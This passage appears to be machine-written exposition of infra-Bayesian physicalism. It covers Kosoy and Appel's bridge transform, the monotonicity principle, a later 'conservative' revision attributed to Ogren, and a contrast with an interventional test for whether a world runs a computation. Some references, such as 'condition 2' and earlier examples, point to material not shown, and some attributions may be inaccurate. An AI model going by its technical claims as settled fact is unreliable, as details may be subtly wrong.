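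Suppose an agent judges worlds by their worst-case loss, and assigns a loss of 0 to an empty world and 10 to a world that runs a computation it regards as terrible. The agent can never rule out that the computation is running, so its worst-case loss is 10 even when nothing physical depends on the result. It will therefore treat an apparently empty world as just as bad as one that runs the computation.

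Under the resulting restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*, running more computations can never increase the loss. Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither experience must be at least as bad as having one, and having one must be at least as bad as having both. More generally, no world can be worse than nothing, and adding a separate world can never make things worse.

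Most people can imagine worlds they consider worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggested that humans might not be perfect physicalists, or that the formalism might be wrong. They also considered accepting the principle. They had thought of removing the principle by keeping only the cases with the largest possible α, but noted that this would conflict with how the transform should behave as knowledge improves.

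Ogren's 2025 revision, with mathematics by Kosoy, takes this route. Its *conservative bridge transform* starts from the maximal weightings in Br(Θ), meaning those for which no other member of Br(Θ) leaves more computational universes open. It then adds the results of the replacements in condition 2 and whatever else is needed to make the set a valid belief. For the lamp that is always on, the revised transform leaves both outputs open, so the program isn't running. With this revision, an agent can prefer that some computations not run.

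The drawback appears in a world with a single physical state and two computational universes. If we know nothing about which universe is correct, the conservative transform leaves both open. If we then learn that the first is correct, it leaves only that one open, so the program counts as running. Learning a mathematical fact changes what we conclude the world runs, even though the description of the physical world is the same. Under the original transform, new knowledge could only remove possibilities, but here it adds one.

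### Where the two answers disagree

We can apply the bridge transform to the world that prints 1101 by treating the output of the backup program with `req = 1` as unknown. If we believe that the last digit is whatever the backup program returns, we allow the history 1100 when the output is 0, and the program counts as running. If we believe instead that the history is 1101 whatever the program returns, the program doesn't count as running under the conservative transform.

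Computing the history and storing it now correspond to two different joint beliefs. Both predict 1101 once we know that the output is 1. The bridge transform gives no way to choose between them, so we still need prior weights. Kosoy and Appel favour weights based on simplicity, but they left open how to define a natural simplicity prior for these hypotheses, and choosing one could bring back some of the difficulties with program length.

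The two approaches also differ on what counts as running a computation. Suppose a world contains a printed book of answers, and we believe the book gives a program's output, whatever that output is. The bridge transform counts the program as running, because we can read the result from the book. Ogren's account similarly counts 63 objects arranged in a 7 by 9 grid as computing 7 × 9. Intervening on the book wouldn't reveal any of the program's intermediate steps, so under the structural test, the book would only count as storing the answer.

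The structural test and the bridge transform also differ about idle parts. With `req = 1`, the structural test requires the backup to act if we set `p` to 0. We could add a program to Γ that calculates what `q` would be in that case, but under the conservative transform this program isn't running if nothing in the actual history depends on its result. The bridge transform is based on what the actual physical state reveals, while the structural test also covers what would happen in states that never occur.

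To intervene on a world program, we need its code, a choice of variables and a set of allowed overrides, but it doesn't matter whether we already know the computation's output. The bridge transform requires a list of programs and physical states, but it doesn't require dividing the world into intermediate variables. It also requires uncertainty about what the programs return, because any mathematical fact built into a hypothesis automatically counts as physically manifest.

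Kosoy and Appel suggest that this may not make the answer subjective, because an agent who has learned a fact is part of the physical world, and the agent's own state now reflects the fact. This argument is less convincing for a hypothesis about a world that the agent doesn't inhabit, where nothing physical has to reflect what the agent knows.

The better test may depend on why we are asking. In Dai's coin game, a predictor might work out the output of S by a different method. Intervening to find the steps of S would then fail, but the bridge transform would still detect the predictor's connection to S, because the $10,000 payment reveals what S returns. An agent deciding whether to pay needs to know about that connection, but finding out whether the predictor is running S itself requires looking for the steps.
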